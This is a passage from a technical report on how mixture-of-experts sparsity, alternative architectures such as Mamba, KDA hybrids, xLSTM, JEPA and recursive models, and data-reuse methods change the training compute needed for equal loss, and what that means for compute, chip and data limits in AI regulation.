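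The 7× figure is a little high. Tian and colleagues write in their introduction that the sparse model had the lower final loss, but when they describe the training run, they write that it nearly matched the dense model. If the dense model's loss was 0.01 lower, the sparse model should be compared with a slightly smaller dense model, with around 5.2 billion parameters according to the DeepMind scaling law. That would reduce the saving to about 6×.

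Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) also found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same number of operations, although they give no overall multiple for the compute saved. As sparsity rises, the best model for a given compute budget has more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Each token then takes less compute, so the developer can train on more tokens.

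The result changes if the total number of parameters is fixed. Apple's researchers then found a best level of sparsity, beyond which the loss rises again because a small model with very few active parameters does too little computation for each token. They write in one passage that this best level falls with more compute, but in the summary that it rises.

Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability. Abnar and colleagues found that denser models did better than sparse models with the same loss at reading comprehension, but not at language understanding or world knowledge. They suspect that some tasks need more computation per token. In their experiments, writing out the reasoning step by step helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Ant Group's dense model scored 48.0 and Ling-mini-beta scored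 35.7. But Ling-mini-beta scored higher on another logic test, 61.3 to 55.6, so the evidence that sparse models are generally worse at reasoning is weak.

### Does the saving grow with compute?

Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures of experts shrinks as models get larger. Tian and colleagues think this result came from training every model on the same amount of text, which leaves the sparse models undertrained. When Tian's team adjusted the amount of text to the compute budget, the saving grew with compute.

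Their fitted formula makes it possible to work out how fast. For experts of roughly the best size, it simplifies to

saving ≈ (A + 0.0163)^(−p)  with p = 0.0761 log₁₀C − 1.025

A is the share of experts that are active and C is the training compute of the sparse model. (This takes the logarithm of compute to base 10 and that of expert size to base 2, which reproduces the 7× they predict.) The formula gives these savings:

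| Share of experts active | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6× | 3.6× | 4.8× |
| 3.1% | 4.6× | 7.2× | 11.5× |
| 0.8% | 6.3× | 11× | 20× |

With 3.1% of experts active, the saving rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew much faster, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase. The last column is an extrapolation to more than a thousand times the compute of the runs used to fit the formula.

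Other work gives less reason to expect growth. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical study, derives the same scaling exponents for sparse and dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Adding experts then mainly shifts the loss curve without making it steeper, so the saving stays constant. Apple's experiments are compatible with this, because extra sparsity lowered the loss by about the same amount at every budget. An older pair of results suggests that the saving may even shrink as models grow. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, calculate from published losses that a dense model needed 5.3 times the parameters to match a mixture of experts with 350 million active parameters, but only 3.7 times to match one with 1.3 billion. Two results are too few to establish a trend, and the calculation ignores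 the floor E.

So the saving probably persists at large scale, and it may grow. For DeepSeek-V3, Ant Group's formula gives a saving of about 12×, which means an equivalent dense model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It would take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the saving stays at 7×, and 1.2 × 10^25 at 3.7×. Only Gundlach's 2× puts the dense model below the European threshold, at 6.6 × 10^24. Sparsity therefore probably kept DeepSeek-V3 out of the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

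The benefit of adding more experts levels off sooner, because the constant 0.0163 in the formula matters more as the active share, A, approaches zero. At 10^22 FLOP, quadrupling the number of experts cuts the active share from 3.1% to 0.8% but raises the saving only from 7.2× to 11×. Even an unlimited number of experts would give a saving of less than 15×.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already get most of this saving. Among the large models released in early 2026, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token (5.4%). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of 397 billion (4.3%), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of about a trillion (3.2%). These shares are similar to DeepSeek-V3's or somewhat lower.

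### Costs in memory and communication

All these savings count operations on paper, while developers pay for chips and time. A model has to keep every expert in memory, including those that the current token does not use. Training takes much more memory than storage does, since the software also keeps a correction and several running averages for each parameter. A common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate DeepSeek-V3 would occupy 10.7 terabytes, the memory of at least 134 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, against 0.6 terabytes or 8 chips for a dense model with 37 billion parameters. (Developers can reduce this by storing some of the values less precisely.)

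The experts are on different chips, so at each layer the system must send every token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Chips often wait for this traffic. They also process many small batches, split among the experts, less efficiently than one large batch.

Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, estimated how this affects the choice of model. They trained about 150 mixtures of experts and fitted a scaling law to the losses. For a fixed number of operations, the sparsest design within their data was always best. They then modeled how fast a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips would run each design. On 512 chips, the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per operation as the densest.

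With the number of chips and days fixed instead of the number of operations, the best designs left between 91.5% and 96.3% of parameters inactive. This share didn't rise with a larger cluster or a longer run. The open-weight models of early 2026 fall in or just outside this range, which suggests their developers faced a similar trade-off.

The number of operations in a training run can be a poor measure of the resulting model's quality. In one of Amazon's examples, which assumes 256 chips running for 20 days, the design with the lowest predicted loss would perform 1.23 × 10^23 operations, at only 12.4% of the chips' peak speed. A denser design would run faster and perform 1.94 × 10^23 operations, but end with a higher loss.

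The speed estimates were fairly accurate, with an average error of 9% to 13% in tests on real hardware. The evidence on loss is weaker. Amazon trained four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters, and two of them swapped ranks depending on whether the comparison used operations or chip time. But the difference between those two was within the noise by the end of training, and the estimates are specific to Amazon's network and software.

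A small student project shows the same problem on a single chip. Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, gave an image classifier eight experts and activated two for each image. The classifier needed fewer operations in its expert layers but processed only 18,469 images per second on an A100, compared with 27,997 for the dense version. Their routing code was simple, and sorting images between experts took more time than the reduced operations saved.

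### Why sparse models can be slower to serve

When a model writes text, its chips often spend more time reading parameters from memory than calculating with them. Operators process many users' requests together in a batch so that each reading of a parameter serves many tokens. In a dense model it serves all B tokens in the batch, but in a mixture of experts, each reading of an expert's parameters serves only Bk/E tokens on average, where k is the number of experts selected for each token and E is the total number of experts.

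Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, researchers at the chip maker AMD, turn this into a rule. Let s = k/E, and let q be how many times as many active parameters a dense model needs to match the mixture of experts. The mixture of experts reads about 1/(qs) times as much feed-forward data per token as the dense model, so it is at a disadvantage whenever qs is less than 1. For DeepSeek-V3, s is 8/256 and they assume that q is 5, so qs is about 0.16 and the sparse model reads more than six times as much.

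They then estimated speeds on 64 chips for requests of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 could handle 244 requests at once, but each expert would receive fewer than 8 tokens at a time. A dense model of equal quality would produce text 4.5 times as fast. With requests of 1,000 tokens, the dense model would still be about twice as fast, mainly because the sparse model would lose time sending tokens between chips.

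These results are calculated, and nobody ran the two models side by side. The q value of 5 comes from models published in 2022. The comparison also seems to favor the dense model, because the AMD formula treats the active share of the whole model as 8/256. That gives a dense equivalent of about 105 billion parameters, whereas five times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses would be 185 billion. The search for the fastest setup split the experts at most eight ways, but spreading them over more chips might help.

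The researchers suggest training a mixture of experts and then distilling it into a dense model for daily use. A developer who did this would keep most of the training compute savings and avoid the slow serving, but would need a second training run.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces the number of earlier tokens that each token is compared with. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2, from late 2025, uses a small network that needs little compute to score the earlier tokens, then runs full attention on only 2,048 of them. For the last token in a text of 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2% of the earlier tokens.

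Skipping comparisons between tokens saves a lot of compute when a model reads or writes long texts, but little in most training. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. When it trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons add about 4% to the 6ND estimate of training compute, so removing all of them would save no more than that. At 131,072 tokens they would add about 67%, but developers usually train on texts of that length only briefly, near the end.

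Sparse attention lowers the compute a developer reports under the law if the developer counts every operation. An estimate from the rule C ≈ 6ND doesn't fall, because the rule leaves out the comparisons that sparse attention reduces.

### Pruning and zero weights

Weight sparsity removes individual connections in the network by setting their parameters to zero. Developers usually do this by pruning, which means training a dense model and then deleting the parameters that matter least. Pruning makes the finished model smaller but saves no training compute, because developers still have to train the full model.

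Training with most weights at zero from the start would save operations in principle. Abnar and colleagues note that a scaling law of the same form as theirs also describes models with pruned connections, so such models might perform well. The main obstacle is the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. If 90% of a block's entries are zero but scattered at random, the chip still multiplies the whole block, and most of those multiplications involve zeros. To skip them, the software would have to store the position of each remaining number and fetch the matching inputs from scattered places in memory, which often takes longer than the multiplications it avoids.

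Zeros in a regular pattern are easier to skip. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported a pattern with two zeros in every group of four numbers, which can at most double the speed of the multiplications. A mixture of experts takes this idea much further by skipping entire blocks, so the chips can run the remaining blocks at closer to normal speed.

Random zeros could also make compute reports ambiguous. A developer who trained a network with 90% zeros might count only the 10% of operations that affect the result, even though the chips performed all of them. A regulator who estimated the total from chip hours would get a figure up to ten times as high.

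### How sparsity affects each kind of limit

The effect of a mixture of experts depends heavily on what a limit counts.

| What the limit counts | Effect of using a mixture of experts |
|---|---|
| Stored parameters | Stricter: all 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 count, though each token uses 37 billion |
| Training FLOP | Looser, by the saving at equal loss |
| Training tokens | Somewhat stricter, because sparse models do best with more text |
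| Chips | Looser, but by less than the FLOP saving, because of memory and slower operation |

In Europe, the number of parameters is among the criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, although its training took less than a tenth of the compute.

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group estimate that the optimal amount of training text at 10^20 FLOP is about 34 billion tokens for a mixture of experts and 22 billion for a dense model. A cap on data would therefore take away part of the mixture of experts' advantage.

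Under a chip limit, a developer can run out of memory before running out of computing power. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities have 1.28 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters in total, however few of them are active. A developer could keep some data in ordinary computer memory, but that would slow training. The American rule on rented chips leaves far more room, since 760 H100s could hold nearly 4 trillion parameters.

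Sparse models also make it harder to estimate training compute from outside. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the length of a run still has to assume what fraction of peak speed the chips reached. If the inspector assumes 40% and the chips ran at 12%, as in Amazon's example, the estimate will be more than three times the true figure.

How much sparsity loosens a FLOP limit depends on which models the drafters based it on. A limit based on dense models loosens by the full saving, perhaps 4× to 12×, once developers switch to mixtures of experts. A limit based on models like DeepSeek-V3 already reflects that saving. In that case, Ant Group's formula suggests that going from DeepSeek-V3's level of sparsity to 0.8% of experts active would loosen a cap of 10^24 FLOP by a further factor of about 1.8.

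## Do alternatives to the transformer learn more from the same compute?

On present evidence, alternatives to the transformer learn slightly more from the same compute. A transformer needs roughly 1.2 times as much training compute to reach the same loss as designs that replace most of its attention with a fixed-size memory. These designs save far more compute when a finished model reads or writes long texts. Joint-embedding predictive architectures and tiny recursive networks, which are often cited as reasons why compute limits will fail, have so far saved compute on images, video and puzzles.

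### From attention to a fixed-size memory

For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values using those weights:

o_t = Σ w_tj v_j  where w_tj = exp(q_t·k_j) / Σ exp(q_t·k_i)

A text of T tokens needs about T²/2 comparisons, so the work grows with the square of the length. While it works on the text, the model also has to store every key and value in a key-value cache, which grows with each token.

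Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the plain product q_t·k_j as the weight. The layer can then add up the keys and values first and apply the query afterwards:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ  o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

S is a square grid of numbers that the layer updates once per token, so computation grows in proportion to the text's length. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that one such unit is equivalent to a recurrent network that stores d² + d numbers, where d is the length of the lists. With d = 128, a common choice, that is 16,512 numbers. An ordinary cache adds 256 numbers per token for the same unit, so it exceeds that size after 65 tokens and is about 2,000 times as large after 128,000.

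State-space models arrive at almost the same formula from control theory. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of its second version as

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + γ_t B_t x_t  y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here x_t is the input, h_t is the memory and y_t is the output. B_t sets where the input goes in the memory, C_t sets what the layer reads out, and γ_t scales the new input. α_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept. The network computes B_t, C_t, γ_t and α_t from the current token, so it can learn to keep a name and let a filler word fade. If α_t stays at 0.9 for 100 tokens, about 0.003% of the original entry is left.

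Newer designs also correct the memory. Suppose that a key already has the value 3 stored under it and the text now gives 5. Plain linear attention adds the two and later returns 8. The delta rule looks up the old value first and writes only the difference, so the layer returns 5. Gated DeltaNet combines this rule with forgetting. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each row of the memory its own rate of forgetting. *OSDN* (2026) writes the KDA update as

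S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Read from right to left, the first term fades the old memory and then removes a share β_t of what it holds under the key k_t. The last term writes the same share of the new value.

Unlike the old LSTM, these networks can process many tokens in parallel during training, because each update is linear in the memory. Developers can therefore train them efficiently on the same chips as transformers.

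### What a fixed-size memory loses

A memory of fixed size cannot hold an exact copy of an arbitrarily long text. If each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be fully independent of each other. When the layer stores more keys than that, the stored values start to interfere, and the layer returns a blend of them.

Lahoti and colleagues compared a transformer with the standard version of Mamba-3, using models of 1.5 billion parameters and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The transformer scored 48.9 at extracting facts from web pages, and Mamba-3 scored 28.5. On documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, the scores were 58.4 and 23.4. The gap was much smaller on ordinary trivia questions (67.5 to 64.5), which a model can often answer from what it learned in training.

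Adding a few attention layers fixes most of this. Lahoti and colleagues also trained a hybrid with five Mamba-3 layers for every attention layer. It scored 58.5 on the web pages and 65.9 on the FDA documents, better than the pure transformer on both. They predict that developers will use linear layers mainly in hybrids.

### Comparisons at equal size or equal compute

The same study trained transformers, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3 on 100 billion tokens each, at four sizes from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, the transformer had a perplexity of 10.51, Mamba-2 had 10.47 and Gated DeltaNet had 10.45. Standard Mamba-3 reached 10.35, and a variant that does more arithmetic per token reached 10.24. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 55.4% for the transformer and 57.6% for that variant.

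The best Mamba-3 variant's loss was 0.026 lower than the transformer's. Under the DeepMind scaling law, that drop is equivalent to using about 1.3 times the compute, and the standard version's drop to about 1.2 times. But the models were matched on size and data, not compute, and the better variant took about 20% longer than the standard one to process a text of 2,048 tokens. Its loss was 0.024 to 0.028 lower than the transformer's at all four model sizes, so there is no sign of a sudden improvement with scale.

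An earlier comparison used far more compute. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for each. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tasks. A pure Mamba-2 model did well on many of them but fell behind when it had to copy from the text, such as when looking up a number in a phone book.

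The test with the widest range of compute compared transformers of the Llama 2 type with xLSTM, a modernized LSTM with a grid-shaped memory. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covers 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The researchers counted attention operations in full instead of using the 6ND rule. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget. They did not test mixtures of experts, hybrids or performance on tasks. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM.

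The researchers' explanation suggests that xLSTM's advantage over the transformer has a limit. When each design had the best size for its compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reached nearly the same loss. The xLSTM did better because its memory updates take less compute than attention, so the same budget could train a larger model.

That saving shrinks as models get wider, if the text length stays the same. Attention adds a fraction of about T/(12w) to the 6ND estimate of training compute, where T is the text length and w is the model's width. At the 8,192 tokens used in most of these runs, this adds 67% for a small transformer that is 1,024 numbers wide, 17% for a typical one with 7 billion parameters, and the 4% mentioned earlier for Llama 3.1 405B. Reducing attention's compute alone therefore saves little when a large model is trained mostly on short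 texts.

Hybrids also seem to have benefits beyond using operations that need less compute. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a network with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer against a transformer with full attention throughout. Both were mixtures of experts. With the same compute, the hybrid reached a training perplexity of 9.23 and the transformer 9.45. By the DeepMind law, the transformer would again need about 1.2 times the compute to match the hybrid. The team's own fit over five model sizes gives about 1.16 times. The team tuned the settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid, so the true saving could be somewhat larger. The five sizes span less than a tenfold range of compute, which is too narrow to tell whether the saving grows with scale.

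They then trained larger versions, with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP each. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to the transformer's 47.2. In mathematics, the two were nearly equal (83.9 to 83.7 on one test and 54.7 each on another). After instruction training, the hybrid scored slightly lower than the transformer on two of the benchmarks, LiveBench and a coding test.

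Researchers have not settled how much attention a hybrid needs. In the tests for *Kimi Linear*, perplexity on separate, high-quality text was 5.65 with three linear layers per attention layer, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. Full attention scored 5.77, better than the hybrid with fifteen. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which also fits loss against training compute, reports that hybrids consistently beat full attention and that seven linear layers per attention layer work well at large compute budgets.

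Claims about finished products are harder to interpret. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Next, a hybrid from September 2025 with 80 billion parameters, cost 9.3% as much to train as its dense Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Those differences alone cut the 6ND estimate of training compute by a factor of about 26, so we can't tell from Alibaba's figure whether the new attention layers helped. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than the previous model, but that gain includes the effects of a sparser mixture of experts and better training methods and data.

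### Training and serving

The case for these designs is much stronger for running a trained model than for training one. Only a quarter of Kimi Linear's attention layers need a cache that grows with the context, so its cache is up to 75% smaller than that of the full-attention version. With a context of a million tokens, it can generate tokens up to six times as fast. It also reads a million-token input 2.9 times as fast, but the two versions take about the same time to read inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

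A transformer can be faster at short lengths. Lahoti and colleagues compared their models with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, running on well-optimized software. Standard Mamba-3 took almost twice as long as Llama to read 2,048 tokens. But it took only about a seventh as long as Llama to read and then write 16,384 tokens.

This saving doesn't count towards a limit on training FLOP, and most pre-training uses texts of only a few thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model writes long answers during training. On Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems, Kimi Linear's accuracy also rose faster than the transformer's during reinforcement learning. A hybrid might therefore loosen a compute limit by more than 1.2 times for developers who train heavily on long answers, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

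### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model in 2025 with linear attention in seven of every eight layers. It went back to full attention for its next model, M2. MiniMax (2025) explained that the cheaper alternatives were not yet clearly better. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it was worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The company also found the software for linear attention less mature.

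MiniMax's M2 has 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, according to LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that all 62 of the model's layers use full attention and that it was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. MiniMax also tested and rejected a hybrid in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens.

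M1 used an older kind of linear attention without the delta rule, so its failure is only weak evidence about KDA. But it shows that a model can match the transformer's benchmark scores and still have a weakness those benchmarks don't detect. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which beat the transformer on most short-text tests but scored lower on texts of 128,000 tokens, averaging 51.2 against the transformer's 52.2. The KDA hybrid averaged 54.5 on the same long-text tests.

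By May 2026, MiniMax had changed course again. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that a diagram for the company's M3 model showed sparse attention and a claimed 15.6-fold speedup in generating text at a million tokens. Unlike linear attention, sparse attention doesn't compress the whole text into a fixed-size memory.

### What large models use in 2026

Hybrids have become common among large open-weight models.

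| Model | Stored parameters | Layers that handle earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (October 2025) | 230 billion | 62 full attention |
| Qwen3.5 (early 2026) | 397 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 full attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 550 billion | Mamba and attention |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA, 24 full attention |
| AliceAI-Foundation (November 2026) | 80 billion | three KDA for each full attention |

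The layer counts for Qwen3.5 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the details of Nvidia's model from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia kept the Mamba hybrid for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

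Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In the November update, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI replaced the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. The largest open-weight family therefore still uses attention, but no longer has any layer with ordinary full attention. Moonshot wrote in July that K3 trailed the best closed models overall. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their largest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids too.

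### JEPA: predicting representations

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) changes what a network learns to predict. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the case for it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argues that a model should predict an abstract description of what comes next and use those predictions to plan, because predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. He thinks language models that write one token at a time will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on his alternative.

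In the video version, training hides part of a clip. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into a representation, a long list of numbers. A predictor P then estimates the representation of the hidden part y:

loss = |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, provides the target. Without this or a similar precaution, the encoder could produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make the loss zero but the representation useless.

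JEPA is a training objective, so it doesn't replace the transformer. In Meta's main versions, both the encoder and the predictor are transformers.

The objective has saved a lot of compute for images. Assran and colleagues at Meta reported in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) that training a large image transformer took less than 1,200 GPU hours, under a tenth of the compute needed to train the same network to reconstruct missing pixels. This compares the objective with only one other method of learning from images, so it doesn't imply a tenfold saving for language.

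Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. Meta then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicted the results of possible movements and chose the one that would bring it closest to the goal. It successfully picked up and placed new objects 65% to 80% of the time in laboratories that were not in its training data. Because the system still needed the million hours of video, the result would not help a developer under a strict cap on total data.

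Language versions are at an early stage. LLM-JEPA (2025), from Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, keeps the usual next-token objective but also trains the model to predict, for example, the representation of a piece of code from its English description. This improved the accuracy of small language models on several tasks, but it needs pairs of matching texts and extra computation in each training step. VL-JEPA, from later that year, has 1.6 billion parameters and answers questions about images and video by predicting the representation of the answer. In a controlled test, it did better than a token-predicting model with twice as many trainable parameters. There seems to be no public comparison of loss or general ability at equal compute for a large JEPA language model.

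### Small recursive models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drew attention in 2025 because they solved puzzles that much larger language models had failed to solve. Both run a small network many times over the same problem. HRM, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters in two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. TRM, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, simplifies this to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess, updates its working notes six times, revises the guess, and then repeats both steps.

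The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids showing a change, and the solver has to find the rule behind it and apply that rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, checked both models on puzzles it keeps private.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, developer / ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2, developer / ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
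| HRM | 27 million | 40% / 32% | 5% / 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% / 40% | 8% / 6% |

These were remarkable scores for such small networks, although general models have since done far better on both sets.

ARC Prize analyzed HRM in August 2025 and found that its two-module design hardly mattered, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of it. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly revising the answer, particularly during training. HRM learned from around 1,000 puzzles, each expanded into as many as 1,000 variants by rotating the grids and changing the colors. The training set included the example pairs from the test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM without the other puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. So the model mostly learned to solve those particular puzzles and transferred little between puzzles.

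That makes HRM a poor guide to general systems. It needs training on examples of each new puzzle, whereas a language model can attempt tasks its developers never anticipated. A narrow puzzle solver is also unlikely to count as a general-purpose model under European law, however much compute it used.

A network with few parameters can still need a lot of training compute if, like TRM, it uses each parameter many times on every example. According to its published code, training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s. Assuming 40% of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than Kimi Linear's developers used for the smallest model in their scaling tests. The 6ND rule would badly underestimate the training compute of such a network unless N counted each parameter every time it was used.

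Repeated passes through the same layers have had some success in language models. Ouro, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities published in October 2025, makes four passes for each token. Its version with 2.6 billion parameters matched models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion. The method saves memory, and there is little evidence so far that it saves training compute.

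### Do any of them change the slope?

None of these alternatives has shown a steeper scaling curve than the transformer at large scale.

| Design | Largest controlled comparison here | Effect on training compute for equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Mamba-3 | 9 × 10^20 FLOP | roughly constant saving, about 1.2× |
| xLSTM | 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP | saving from cheaper attention, smaller in wide models |
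| Hybrids | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | roughly constant saving, about 1.2× |
| JEPA for language | small models only | unknown |
| Recursive models | small models and puzzles | unknown |

The xLSTM runs are the best evidence on slope because they cover more than four orders of magnitude. If xLSTM's slope advantage over the transformer matched the transformer's over the LSTM, its saving would have grown about 18-fold over that range. Beck and colleagues attribute the saving to replacing attention with cheaper operations, which could not make it grow that much. Their result does suggest that a recurrent memory need not scale badly, which somewhat supports Epoch AI's doubts about the old LSTM's slope.

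For a cap at 10^24 FLOP, a saving of 1.2× is worth about two months of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Developers of open-weight models have largely taken it already. The remaining uncertainty is about JEPA and recursion in general language models, where a large gain is possible but the experiments that could reveal one have yet to appear. (Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once, mainly promise to save data.)

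## How far can training data be cut, and what does human learning show?

In experiments on small datasets, researchers have cut the text a language model needs by a factor of roughly 4 to 13, mostly by using far more compute on each token. Children learn to speak from about 100,000 times fewer words than a large language model is trained on. Much deeper cuts therefore seem possible, but nobody has found a method that achieves them.

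### What a data cap does to the loss

With DeepMind's constants from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a cap of 10^12 tokens keeps the loss above the 1.87 calculated earlier, and a cap of 10^13 keeps it above about 1.78, however large the model is. Each tenfold cut in data almost doubles the penalty B/D^β, since 10^0.28 ≈ 1.9.

A larger model can make up for missing text only up to a point. The formula gives Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a loss of 1.82. With only 10 trillion tokens, Meta could have reached the same loss with about 900 billion parameters, at 1.4 times the compute. With less than about 3.2 trillion tokens, no model of any size could have reached that loss in a single pass over the data.

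These numbers are illustrations. The constants date from 2022, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values. DeepMind's error margins were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 experiments and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500. The re-estimated constants put the two minimums at about 1.90 and 1.85, so the stricter cap would make less difference than the old constants suggest. The old constants remain in use, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

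### Repeating the same text

The formula assumes that the model trains on each token once. The simplest way to get more from limited text is to train on it several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than after a single pass over 178 billion tokens. To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

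D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. These estimates use a fitted constant of about 15, which sets how quickly repetition loses value.

In practice, the loss can rise again after too many passes because the model overfits, meaning it starts to memorize its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports that small changes to the training recipe delayed this. Smaller batches, which make the model adjust its parameters after reading less text, helped. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens, improved for only 8 passes with a batch of 512 sequences but for 20 with a batch of 64. Cutting the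 documents into new sequences for every pass and restraining the parameters that represent individual tokens extended this to 32 passes. Together, the changes lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.95.

Small batches make training slower. The training steps have to run one after another, so there is a limit to how much extra chips can shorten the run. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss.

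### Regularization and ensembles

Regularization is any technique that discourages memorizing. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much regularization could help with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, larger models kept getting better. Their loss approached an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual settings.

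Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble does better than its members because each one makes partly different mistakes. They estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the gain stays about the same on larger datasets, although the fits are noisy.

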